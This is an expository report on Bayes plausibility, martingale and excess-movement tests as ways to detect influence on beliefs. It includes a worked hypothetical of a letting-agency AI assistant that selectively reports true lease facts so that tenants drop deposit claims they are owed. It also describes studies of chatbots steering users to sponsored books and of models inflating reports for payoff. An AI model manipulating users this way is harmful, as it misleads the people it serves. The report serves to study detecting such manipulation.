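# Bayes Plausibility and the Martingale Property as Tests of Influence on Beliefs

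## Why a Bayesian's average posterior equals the prior

Bayes plausibility and the martingale property are two names for one constraint on rational belief. A person who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can expect to change her mind, but she cannot expect the evidence to raise or lower her confidence on average. If she thought that tomorrow's evidence would on balance make her more confident, she would have reason to be more confident today. Economists use the constraint to study persuasion and to test whether people handle information rationally, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s over the closely related reflection principle.

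The constraint may also offer a way to detect influence. A researcher who studies people talking to an AI chatbot can often measure their beliefs before and after the conversation, but has no practical way to judge the quality of every answer as evidence. If evidence alone cannot move the average belief in a predictable direction, a steady shift in one direction suggests some other influence, perhaps flattery or pressure. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the constraint covers and whose expectations it concerns.

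### Bayes' rule and a two-line proof

Take a user who wonders whether her landlord may legally keep her deposit, and call the proposition that he may H. Her prior, P(H), is the probability she gives H before she learns anything new: a number between 0, certainty that H is false, and 1, certainty that it is true. A signal is anything she then observes that may change that number, in this case the chatbot's answer. Bayes' rule yields her posterior, which is her probability for H after a signal s:

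P(H | s) = P(s | H) × P(H) / P(s)

The likelihood, P(s | H), is how probable she thinks the signal s would be if H were true. P(s) is how probable she thinks s is overall, counting both the case where H is true and the case where it is false. So the posterior is the fraction of all situations with signal s in which H is true.

Now average her possible posteriors, giving each one the weight P(s):

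P(s) × P(H | s) = P(H and s), for every signal s

Σ P(s) × P(H | s) = Σ P(H and s) = P(H)

The first line is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(s). The second sums the first over all signals. The total is P(H) because exactly one signal will arrive, so the cases "H and s" cover every way H can be true without overlapping. This is an instance of the law of iterated expectations, by which the average of a conditional expectation over all possible values of the conditioning variable equals the unconditional expectation. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calls a distribution of posteriors "Bayes plausible" when its average equals the prior.

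Suppose the chatbot answers "yes" or "no" and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Three users know this and have priors for H of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The first user would hear "yes" if H is true and the chatbot is right (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), or if H is false and the chatbot is wrong (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). She therefore gives "yes" a probability of 0.32. Half of that comes from the case where H is true, so her posterior after a "yes" is 0.5. She gives "no" a probability of 0.68, of which only 0.04 comes from the case where H is true, so her posterior after a "no" is 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.059. The same calculation works for the other two users.

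| User's prior | Chance of "yes", by her own reckoning | Posterior after "yes" | Posterior after "no" | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.973 | 0.692 | 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9 |

All three people expect their beliefs to change, some of them by a lot. The doubter in the first row has about one chance in three of a rise of 0.30 and two chances in three of a fall of 0.14, and these changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities. For the believer in the last row, a "yes" is likely and raises her belief a little, while a "no" is unlikely and lowers it a lot. The result doesn't require a Bayesian's belief to stay the same, or to be as likely to rise as to fall, though people sometimes read it that way.

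### Any distribution that averages to the prior is possible

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some signal structure. For each posterior q that the user is to reach with probability t, their construction includes a signal that arrives with probability q × t / P(H) when H is true and (1 − q) × t / (1 − P(H)) when H is false. By Bayes' rule, this signal leads to the posterior q, and its overall probability is t. The construction needs the averaging condition only to ensure that the likelihoods add up to 1. Under H, they do so exactly when the products q × t add up to P(H).

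Suppose the prior is again 0.2, and we want a posterior of 0.6 one time in five and 0.1 the other four times. The average posterior is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2, which equals the prior, so some source can produce these posteriors. The recipe gives a source that raises an alarm with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. A user who consults this source will become less confident in H four times out of five, even though nothing is wrong with her or the source. Counting how many people became more or less confident therefore can't show whether something is wrong. A test has to average the changes in confidence, taking their sizes into account.

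Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, describes the forward direction as a trivial consequence of iterated expectations and credits an earlier version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper as the first in economics, to his knowledge, to formalize the converse. The converse matters more for detecting influence because it limits what one user's beliefs can reveal. As long as the average posterior equals the prior, Bayesian rationality by itself places no other restriction on the distribution of posteriors. An interested party who chooses what evidence the user will see can therefore change the user's actions without shifting her average belief.

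### Many conversations

Users come back. Write p₁ for the user's belief after her first conversation, p₂ after her second, and so on. The two-line proof applies afresh at every step, with her current probabilities in place of her original ones, so

E[ next belief | everything she knows now ] = present belief

This is the martingale property. The word comes from gambling, where it describes a player's fortune in a fair game. Whatever has happened so far, the player's expected fortune after the next round equals their current fortune. Suppose the doubter with a prior of 0.2 gets two answers, each 80% accurate, whose errors are independent. Before hearing either, she has a 16% chance of finishing at 0.8, a 32% chance of finishing back at 0.2 after conflicting answers, and a 52% chance of finishing near 0.015. The average is still 0.2. If the first answer is "yes" and raises her to 0.5, she is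 then equally likely to move to 0.8 or 0.2, so the earlier rise doesn't help predict the direction of her next move.

Real conversations rarely give the user a clear "yes" or "no". After an hour of talk, she may have changed her opinion without knowing which sentence changed it, in which case there seems to be no proposition for her to condition on. Huttegger addresses this problem in two papers. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) treats learning as a black box that turns present probabilities into future ones, and assumes only that the process does not foreseeably lead to harmful decisions. A martingale principle follows, at least for finite probability spaces. *Superconditioning* (2024) represents such opaque shifts as ordinary conditioning in a more finely divided probability space. So the constraint still holds when neither the user nor the researcher can list the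 signals, provided the user regards the process as learning.

### From one user to a population

A researcher can conclude almost nothing from one user's prior and posterior, because any single change is compatible with the rule unless the user started at probability 0 or 1 and then moved. The test therefore needs many changes. Let user i begin at pᵢ and end at qᵢ. The mean drift is the average of qᵢ − pᵢ over all users. If each difference has expectation zero, so does the mean drift, and with enough users whose signals are independent, the observed value should be close to zero.

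The researcher can run this test without working out how good the chatbot's answers were as evidence, because the likelihoods cancelled in the proof. The users can have different priors. Each change is measured from that user's own starting point, so the doubter and the believer in the table can go into the same average. They can even have asked about different propositions, as long as the researcher fixes in advance which direction counts as up (for instance, towards the product on sale or towards one political party).

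Sometimes nobody measured the priors. Asking people for a probability before the conversation can itself affect the result, since some will stick to the number they gave and others will guess what the study is about. Random assignment gets round this. Suppose a researcher assigns users by lot either to talk to the chatbot or not to, and asks everyone for a probability once, at the end. Then three steps connect what she can see:

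1. By the martingale property, the chatbot group's mean posterior should equal its own mean prior, which she never observed.
2. By random assignment, that mean prior should equal the mean prior of the control group, apart from sampling error.
3. The control group had no conversation, so the mean belief it reports at the end is its mean prior.

The difference between the two groups' final means thus estimates the mean drift. Unlike a before-and-after measurement, this comparison removes most of the effect of any news that breaks during the study, because both groups hear it.

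Comparing a chatbot group with a control group is less precise than measuring the same people twice. Suppose the three users in the table each represent a third of the population, and their signals arrive as often as they expect. With 500 people measured twice, the standard error of the mean drift would be about 0.010. With 500 people in a chatbot group and another 500 in a control group, it would be about 0.021, because the estimate would now include the large differences between believers and doubters that subtracting each person's first answer had removed. Without individual changes, a researcher also can't check whether people who began at 0.2 drifted up while people who began at 0.9 drifted down.

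### Whose expectation

Each average so far has been weighted by the user's own probabilities. The doubter's posteriors average to 0.2 because she gives "yes" a probability of 0.32. The user in the middle row gives it 0.50 and the believer 0.74. If all three ask the same chatbot the same question, at most one of these probabilities can match how often it actually answers "yes". The proof concerns each user's subjective distribution, meaning the probabilities she assigns to the signals she might receive, but a researcher's data come from the true distribution, meaning the frequencies with which those signals occur. A researcher who infers from "each user expects no drift" that "the data should show no drift" must also assume that the two distributions agree, at least well enough for the discrepancies to cancel across users.

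Any use of the test depends mainly on that assumption. Molavi points out that a group of people can fail a martingale test either because they are not Bayesian or because they are Bayesian but mistaken about how their signals are generated. Reasonable people can make this mistake. A tenancy lawyer who knows that the landlord may keep the deposit will expect the chatbot to answer "yes" 80% of the time, and will therefore expect the doubter to move from 0.2 to about 0.41. The lawyer can predict the direction of the doubter's change, which the doubter cannot do, even though the chatbot is honest throughout.

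Part of the constraint does carry over to onlookers with different priors. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), in *When several bayesians agree that there will be no reasoning to a foregone conclusion*, ask when an investigator could design an experiment that is certain to leave her less confident in a hypothesis, and give sufficient conditions under which she cannot. With finitely many signals, she cannot because if every possible posterior were below her prior, their average would be too. They also consider an onlooker who accepts the investigator's statistical model but starts from a different prior. In the finite case, if he thinks the same signals are possible, he must agree that the experiment cannot be certain to lower her confidence, but he need not agree that the expected change is zero. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, characterize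 which distributions of posteriors an experiment can induce when people's priors differ, a case in which the simple averaging condition is no longer enough by itself.

### The reflection principle

Philosophers reached the same constraint by asking how a person should regard her own future opinions. Bas van Fraassen, in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), defends a principle he had proposed in 1984. In its numerical form, a person's probability for A should be x on the supposition that her later probability for A will be x. It follows that her present probability equals her present expectation of the later one. His example is a weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. An acquaintance studies the forecaster's manual and finds that, whatever data come in overnight, following it will bring the figure below 20% by morning. Van Fraassen thinks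 one can see that something is wrong with the forecaster's procedures without any argument about bets or losses, because the evening forecast was supposed to be the best available estimate of the morning one.

But people are not always right to trust their later selves. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the standard counterexamples. In one, due to David Christensen, you are certain to take a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. The Reflection principle would require you to be 99% confident now, which is absurd. In another, from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi knows how a coin landed, but he is so eloquent that you will end up entirely sure of whatever he reports. You should not trust him completely now merely because you expect to do so later.

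Van Fraassen keeps the reflection principle. He argues that a person under hypnosis is not expressing an opinion of her own, so the principle doesn't apply to her, and that a person who can still manage her opinions should, once warned, commit herself to changing them only for good reasons. In Briggs's restricted version, you must defer to your future belief if you are certain that you will update by Bayes' rule and that the evidence you update on will be true. The second condition is needed because a drug could plant false evidence, which you would then update on correctly. A chatbot could do the same to the tenant by inventing a court ruling. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, similarly reads the original principle as being about learning, or favourable epistemic changes in general.

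For anyone who falls short of that certainty, Briggs supplies a correction. If your later belief will be r, your present belief on that supposition should be r − D, where D is the expected departure: the amount by which you expect r to exceed what your evidence will support, judged by your present lights. Averaging this formula over all the values r might take gives

expected later belief − present belief = average expected departure

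Any shift that a person can foresee in her own belief must be fully accounted for by something other than good updating on true evidence. In the drug case, none of the shift comes from such updating. If users' expectations about their signals are also accurate, the same is true of the mean drift that a researcher measures across a population, so a nonzero drift is a sign that something besides evidence moved people.

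However, departures with opposite signs can cancel in the average. If Persi reports heads, you will be certain of heads, although Briggs calculates that your belief should be at most 0.95, so the departure is +0.05. If he reports tails, your belief in heads will drop to 0 when it should be 0.05, so the departure is −0.05. You expect each report half the time, so your expected later belief in heads is 0.5, the same as your belief now, even though Persi will make you overconfident whichever way the coin falls.

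## The prosecutor example: changing decisions without changing the average belief

In Persi's case, errors cancel out in the average, but a source can also leave the average belief unchanged when there are no errors. Kamenica and Gentzkow open their paper with a prosecutor facing a judge who believes exactly what the evidence warrants in every case. The prosecutor still obtains twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

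The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and we assume she convicts. A prosecutor who aimed to raise her belief to 0.51 to be safe would get only slightly fewer convictions.) Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. With no further evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. If an investigation revealed whether each defendant was guilty, she would convict 30% of them.

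The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, so he cannot lie or hide anything.

### Deriving the best investigation

The averaging condition sets a ceiling on what he can achieve. Let c be the share of cases that end in conviction. In those cases the judge's belief is at least 0.5, and in the rest it is at least 0. Her beliefs must average 0.3, so

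0.3 ≥ 0.5 × c + 0 × (1 − c), and therefore c ≤ 0.6

He reaches the ceiling only if her posterior is exactly 0.5 whenever she convicts and exactly 0 whenever she acquits. Any confidence above 0.5 is wasted, because 0.5 is already enough to convict, and so is any suspicion that remains when she acquits. A posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 do average 0.3, and the earlier recipe for building a signal gives the investigation that produces them:

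P(report of guilt | guilty) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1

P(report of guilt | innocent) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7

The investigation therefore incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones, and clears the other four in seven. Among 1,000 defendants the results are:

| Report | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Judge's posterior | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 300 | 300 | 0.5 | 600 convictions |
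| Points to innocence | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 acquittals |

The judge's belief rises by 0.2 in 600 cases and falls by 0.3 in 400. The rises and falls each total 120, so the average change is zero, yet convictions go from none to 600. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions, but this doesn't help her, because half of the defendants the report incriminates really are guilty.

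The judge also gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 700 innocent defendants and wrong about the 300 guilty ones. With the report, she convicts all 300 guilty defendants but also 300 innocent ones, so she is again right about 700 and wrong about 300.

Checking the judge's beliefs against the truth wouldn't reveal the prosecutor's influence either. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) points out that a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule in this model should be well calibrated: among the cases in which she gives guilt a probability of 0.5, about half the defendants should be guilty. Her excess movement, the sum of squared belief changes minus the fall in uncertainty, also averages zero.

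The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts only if her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. A fall from 0.3 to 0 doesn't change the verdict, since she would acquit at either belief, while a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 wins him a conviction. If the judge instead imposed a fine proportional to her belief, no investigation could change the average fine, because no investigation can change her average belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the highest rate at which a sender can get a yes is the prior divided by the threshold, provided the prior is below the threshold. People who are already close to acting are therefore the most exposed to this influence. With a prior of 0.45, the prosecutor could obtain convictions in 90% of cases.

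### An assistant that reports only true facts

The tenants from the earlier example can take the judge's place. Suppose a letting agency offers an AI assistant to 1,000 departing tenants, each of whom wonders whether her landlord is entitled to keep her deposit. The tenants know that this is true in 300 of the cases, so each starts with a probability of 0.3 that her landlord is in the right. A tenant will drop her claim if that probability is at least 0.5. The agency wants as many tenants as possible to drop their claims.

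The assistant could look up the inspection report, which would settle each case. Instead, it always checks whether the lease contains a particular cleaning clause and truthfully reports what it finds. The clause appears in all 300 leases where the landlord may keep the deposit and in 300 of the other 700. The 600 tenants who hear that their lease has the clause raise their probability that the landlord may keep the deposit from 0.3 to 0.5 and drop their claims, although half of them are owed the money. The other 400 learn that their lease lacks the clause, so the deposit is theirs and their probability falls to 0. The mean drift across all 1,000 tenants is zero.

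The scheme depends on the clause being an imperfect guide. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, note that a prosecutor who couldn't use chance in his investigation could do no better than reveal the truth, which would lower the conviction rate to 30%. The assistant doesn't need to randomize, though, because some leases contain the clause for reasons unrelated to the deposit, which gives the agency enough randomness.

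Never looking up the inspection report has the same effect as reading it and leaving it out, provided that the assistant does the same for everyone and the tenants know this. If the assistant instead mentions the report only when it favours the landlord, a tenant who knows this will treat silence as proof that she is owed the deposit, so she will always learn which side the report favours. Her belief that the landlord is entitled to the deposit will go to 1 if she hears about the report and to 0 if she doesn't, and the average will again be 0.3.

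The average belief stays the same in all these variants because the likelihoods, which cancel in the proof of Bayes plausibility, already reflect any searching, choosing and withholding done before the answer appeared. A self-serving selection of facts changes the likelihoods, and a user who knows the likelihoods accounts for that selection when updating.

Developers can already train language models to choose what to disclose. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to protect the person or organisation they act for (the principal) by withholding information that the principal is free to keep private. The training reduced leaks without a matching rise in deception. Human reviewers confirmed false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, and the rates were similar before and after training. The purpose is legitimate, and the benchmark excludes cases where the law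 requires disclosure. A letting agency could use the same kind of control over what the assistant mentions for a less innocent purpose.

### A committed sender and a receiver who knows the rule

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends on two assumptions. The first is that he commits to an investigation before he knows what it will show and cannot distort or conceal the result afterwards. The second is that the judge knows which investigation he chose.

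If the prosecutor cannot commit, his advantage may disappear. Kamenica and Lin consider the same courtroom under cheap talk, where he can say anything without penalty and the judge cannot check it. He would claim guilt in every case, so she would learn nothing from his claim and would acquit everyone. Mean drift is again zero, here because her belief never changes.

But a sender does not need full commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) split this assumption into three parts: the receiver sees what information the sender gathers, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender cannot falsify it. They drop the first two and keep the third. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer adopts it only if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. The seller runs some number of studies, which the customer cannot observe,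 and shows her one favourable result if there is one.

Suppose the seller runs two studies on average, with an even chance after each study that it can run another. In the equilibrium that Arieli and Stewart construct, a good product always gets a favourable result and a bad one gets a favourable result in a fifth of studies. If the customer assumed the seller had run only one study, a favourable result would make her 83% sure that the product is good. She knows the seller may have picked the result from several, so her belief rises only to 75%, which is just enough for her to adopt. This happens two times in three, and otherwise her belief falls to 0, so it still averages 50%. The seller does as well as if it had been fully committed, even though the customer rightly suspects it of hiding bad results.

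In other settings, suspicion can lower the sender's payoff. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), the sender first runs a public experiment and may then run private ones. The sender can fall short of the full-commitment payoff if the receiver is unsure how many private experiments are possible and the best public experiment leaves her at a belief from which further good news would still help the sender. The prosecutor doesn't have this problem, because the judge already convicts at a belief of 0.5, and at 0 nothing he shows her can change her mind.

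The second assumption matters more for the test. Dai and colleagues define a naive belief as the one a receiver would hold if she assumed the sender had disclosed everything. A naive customer in the previous example would still see a favourable study two times in three, but her belief would then go to 0.83, and her average belief would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56. A researcher would measure a positive drift even though the seller had done nothing different, because the customer does not know how the seller picks its results.

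Whether language models satisfy either assumption is open to argument. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truthful AI Advisors* that cheap talk is the better model, because an AI adviser speaks after it has seen the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. They gave eight models a number between 0 and 1 and a payoff for getting the receiver to overestimate it by a set amount. Under the standard prompts, the models typically reported the true number plus that amount. A receiver who knows the amount can subtract it and recover the true number. If the amount is 0.12, a receiver who takes the report at face value will overestimate by 0.12 on average, and a test of the mean would detect this.

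Their argument about commitment seems too strong for a deployed assistant, though. Kamenica discusses a school that knows every student's ability before it assigns a grade. The school still counts as committed because it applies one publicly known grading policy to a large population. An assistant with fixed weights and fixed instructions also applies one rule to thousands of users, at least until its operator changes it. The comparison is weakest on whether the rule is publicly known, since few users could say which facts an assistant tends to leave out.

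### Testing the decisions

A mean drift of zero is therefore no evidence that a source is harmless. When an outcome depends on a threshold, as it does when people buy, vote, sue or sign, the researcher has to measure the outcome itself. Random assignment works for this as it does for beliefs. If a random half of the tenants consult the agency's assistant, 60% of them will drop their claims, compared with 0% of the other tenants.

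*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments of this type, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot, which in one condition had instructions to steer them towards sponsored titles. The researchers recorded whether each reader picked a sponsored book, preferred keeping it to taking a dollar, and noticed any steering. Persuasion changed which books people chose, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many kept their choice. No one had to state a probability. The design would detect influence from either selective use of true facts or plain salesmanship, but it can't distinguish between them.

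Honest information also changes decisions, so a change in decisions does not prove manipulation. An assistant that looked up every inspection report would raise the share of dropped claims from 0% to 30%, and all of those tenants would be right to give up. The researcher therefore also needs to compare users' decisions either with those of users who received fuller information or with the facts as they later emerge. The agency's assistant does badly on both comparisons. Twice as many tenants drop their claims as would with the full facts, and 70% decide correctly, the same share as among tenants who consulted nobody.

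Decision rates can also conflict with Bayesian updating, but only when they are extreme. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) works out which combinations of prior, preferences and action frequencies could arise from rational use of some information. For the judge, this condition reduces to the ceiling derived above, so any conviction rate from 0% to 60% is possible, including the prosecutor's 60%. A rate of 70% would mean that she was misinformed or was not updating by Bayes' rule.

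Observing decisions also can't replace measuring beliefs. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines what someone who sees only the verdicts in the courtroom example can infer about the prior. If the judge convicts 40% of defendants, the prior probability of guilt could be as low as 20%, with half of the convicted guilty and none of the acquitted, or as high as 70%, with all of the convicted guilty and half of the acquitted. Similarly, if a researcher knows how many tenants dropped their claims but not what they believed beforehand, a range of prior beliefs could explain the result.

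## Forecasters and betting markets: testing how far beliefs move

A researcher who has asked the same people many times can check how much their beliefs moved in total, as well as their mean drift. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) work out how much movement is reasonable. A Bayesian changes her mind because she has learned something, so on average she should also become more certain.

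In one example, a woman named Abigail is following a presidential election. She first gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning, raises it to 54% and then 78% after two revelations, and lowers it to 44% after an economic forecast. Her belief rises by only 9 points overall, but it moves by 19, 24 and 34 points along the way, and she ends up less sure who will win than she was at the start.

### Movement and uncertainty

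Augenblick and Rabin define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's belief. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), the variance of an event to which she currently assigns probability p. Uncertainty is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when she is sure either way. Excess movement is movement minus the fall in uncertainty over the same period.

Abigail's movement is 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or about 0.209. Her uncertainty has risen by 0.019, which brings her excess movement to about 0.228.

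For a Bayesian with correct expectations about her signals, excess movement averages zero. To see why, take a single change, from a to b:

movement = (b − a)²

fall in uncertainty = a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)

excess movement = (b − a)² − a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) = (b − a)(1 − 2a)

Multiplying out the middle expression cancels the b² terms and leaves (1 − 2a)(b − a). Before the signal arrives, she knows a, so only b − a is uncertain. By the martingale property, the expected value of b − a is zero, so the expected excess movement is also zero. The same holds at every later step. Adding up the steps gives the theorem that, over any period, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the signals are and however many arrive.

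The test needs squared changes. If movement were the sum of absolute changes, nothing would cancel, and a Bayesian's total movement could be arbitrarily large given enough tiny updates.

Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and wonders whether both will be heads. She starts at 0.25. Half the time, the first toss is tails, so her belief falls to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. Otherwise, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75) because she has none left by the end.

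Whenever people eventually learn the answer, their initial uncertainty fixes their average movement. Even a single history can therefore be grounds for rejecting Bayesian updating if the beliefs in it move enough. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and ends up certain should have an average movement of 0.25, and since movement is never negative, it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that this 5% cutoff can be lowered to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true figure is nearer 1.31.

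However, small changes in belief over a single history can't rule out Bayesian updating. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and the campaign is so long that the chance of a gaffe on any one day is tiny. If he never makes one, a Bayesian observer's belief that he will win rises slightly each day, and the sum of her squared changes is close to zero.

The prosecutor's judge, who moves from 0.3 to 0.5 in 60% of cases and to 0 in the rest, passes this test as well:

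movement = 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06

fall in uncertainty = 0.3 × 0.7 − (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06

Measuring beliefs more finely therefore doesn't help to catch a sender who works by choosing which facts to look up.

### What a uniform push looks like

The factor 1 − 2a is positive when a person's starting belief is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. Positive excess movement therefore means that beliefs tend to move towards 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty, and negative excess movement means that they tend to move away from it. When the starting belief is 0.5, the factor is zero, so the test can't detect a tendency to move in either direction.

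Suppose a chatbot persuades every user to raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.6, whatever the facts. Each user's movement is 0.01, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Her excess movement is therefore zero, and the average would still be zero across a million such users. But the mean drift is 0.1, which a researcher would notice almost at once.

Excess movement can average zero even when users don't all start at 0.5. If the chatbot adds the same amount d to everybody's belief, the average excess movement is d × (1 − 2 × the mean prior), which is zero whenever the mean prior is 0.5. For example, half the users might go from 0.3 to 0.4, contributing +0.04 each, and the other half from 0.7 to 0.8, contributing −0.04 each. When the mean prior isn't 0.5, the statistic detects the push, but its sign depends on where people began. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 gives +0.06, while the same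 push from 0.8 to 0.9 gives −0.06.

Now suppose the doubters go from 0.2 to 0.4 and an equal number of believers go from 0.8 to 0.6. The mean drift is zero, but every user has an excess movement of 0.12. When the mean drift is zero, the average excess movement is minus twice the covariance between priors and changes in belief, so it contains the same information as a regression of change on prior.

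### Which errors give which sign

Augenblick and Rabin did not design the test to find persuaders. They wanted to detect four familiar errors in reasoning, which they put into one formula. Write a person's odds as p/(1 − p), and let the likelihood ratio be the probability of the signal if the proposition is true divided by its probability if it is false. Then

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

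For a Bayesian, α and β are both 1. Someone with β above 1 overreacts to signals, and someone with β below 1 underreacts. Someone with α below 1 gives her prior too little weight (base-rate neglect). Someone with α above 1 gives it too much, which Augenblick and Rabin treat as a form of confirmation bias.

The doubter in this report's first table illustrates the signs. She starts with a belief of 0.2 and consults a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4 for a "yes" and 1/4 for a "no", and she hears "yes" 32% of the time.

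| Way of updating | α | β | After "yes" | After "no" | Average posterior | Average excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Overreaction | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.266 | +0.040 |
| Underreaction | 1 | 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.182 | −0.011 |
| Base-rate neglect | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.289 | +0.053 |
| Confirmation bias | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.074 | −0.075 |

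A person who neglects her prior updates as if it were nearer to 0.5, which shifts her posteriors in that direction. Overreaction to evidence also shifts the average posterior towards 0.5, though this is less obvious because she overshoots in both directions. If her prior is low, she has much more room to overshoot upwards than downwards, so the overshoot after a surprising "yes" outweighs the overshoot after a "no" in the average.

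In a group of only doubters, mean drift would reveal all four errors. But a believer who starts at 0.8 and makes the same error drifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. In a balanced group the drifts cancel, but the excess movements add up because they all have the same sign.

Augenblick and Rabin compare the tests by simulation. Each simulated person starts with a belief of 0.5 and receives a long run of signals, each 75% accurate. The table shows how often each test rejects Bayesian updating at the 5% level when applied to 100 such histories.

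| What is wrong | Excess movement | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|
| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 63% | 8% |
| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 62% | 3% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 70% | 3% |
| Confirmation bias (α = 1.2) | 100% | 10% |
| Correct updating from a prior of 0.6 that should be 0.5 | 6% | 52% |

In the last row, honest signals are correcting a mistaken prior. Nobody is reasoning badly or manipulating anyone, but the mean-drift test still flags this case more than half the time. The excess-movement test misses it, which Augenblick and Rabin suggest may be an advantage for researchers who care more about faulty reasoning than about bad priors. This could also be an advantage for someone looking for a persuader, but the test would also miss a persuader who pushed people up from 0.5.

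### Forecasters, a baseball website and a betting exchange

The paper's 2019 manuscript applies the test to three sets of beliefs. For each set, Augenblick and Rabin divide total movement by the total fall in uncertainty. This ratio should be 1 for correctly informed Bayesians.

| Whose beliefs | Belief observations | Events | Movement / fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
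| Fangraphs, a baseball statistics site | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a British betting exchange | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.046 |

The forecasters were 3,408 people recruited through scientific and professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. They gave probabilities for geopolitical events and could revise them at any time. The organisers encouraged revision and paid for participation, not for accuracy. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gain in certainty warranted, an excess more than four standard errors from zero. Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. Among forecasters who made an above-average number of forecasts, it had a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of the year.

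The half a million forecasts covered only 291 events, and a surprising piece of news would have moved many forecasters on the same day. Augenblick and Rabin therefore allow for correlation within each event, as well as within each forecaster, when they compute standard errors. A study in which thousands of users ask a chatbot about the same few questions would have to do the same.

No one was trying to persuade these forecasters, so a researcher who found 20% excess movement among chatbot users could not attribute it to the chatbot. The figure also doesn't show that the forecasters failed to apply Bayes' rule. The overreacting doubter in the table above behaves exactly like a Bayesian who thinks the chatbot is right 94% of the time when it is right 80% of the time, and neither this test nor mean drift can distinguish the two.

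Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. When Kevin Kouzmanoff hit a home run in the eighth inning of a game in May 2008, the San Diego Padres' chance went from 26.8% to 59.6%. The site bases its estimates on how often teams won from similar situations over roughly the previous ten years. These probabilities move about 7% too little, and with nearly a million observations, the difference is undoubtedly real. Augenblick and Rabin can only guess at the reason, but the game may have changed. If teams with a late lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the site's estimates will stay too uncertain until the end and then gain too much certainty.

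An algorithm of this kind can fail the test and still be well calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin give the extreme example of a person who forgets everything but the latest signal. When she says 80%, the event happens 80% of the time, but she keeps changing her mind forever without becoming any more certain. The test for excess movement detects this because it compares each belief with the next one, rather than with the outcome as calibration does.

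On Betfair, people bet against each other during a match, and the odds imply a probability that a given team will win. Augenblick and Rabin keep one price a minute to remove high-frequency trading noise. This leaves a 4.6% excess, which falls to 1.2% when they also drop very small trades. With those trades dropped, the ratio ranges from 0.99 for basketball to 1.16 for American football. If we assume that prices represent beliefs, the market comes much closer to the Bayesian ideal than the individual forecasters do.

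### Noise in the answers

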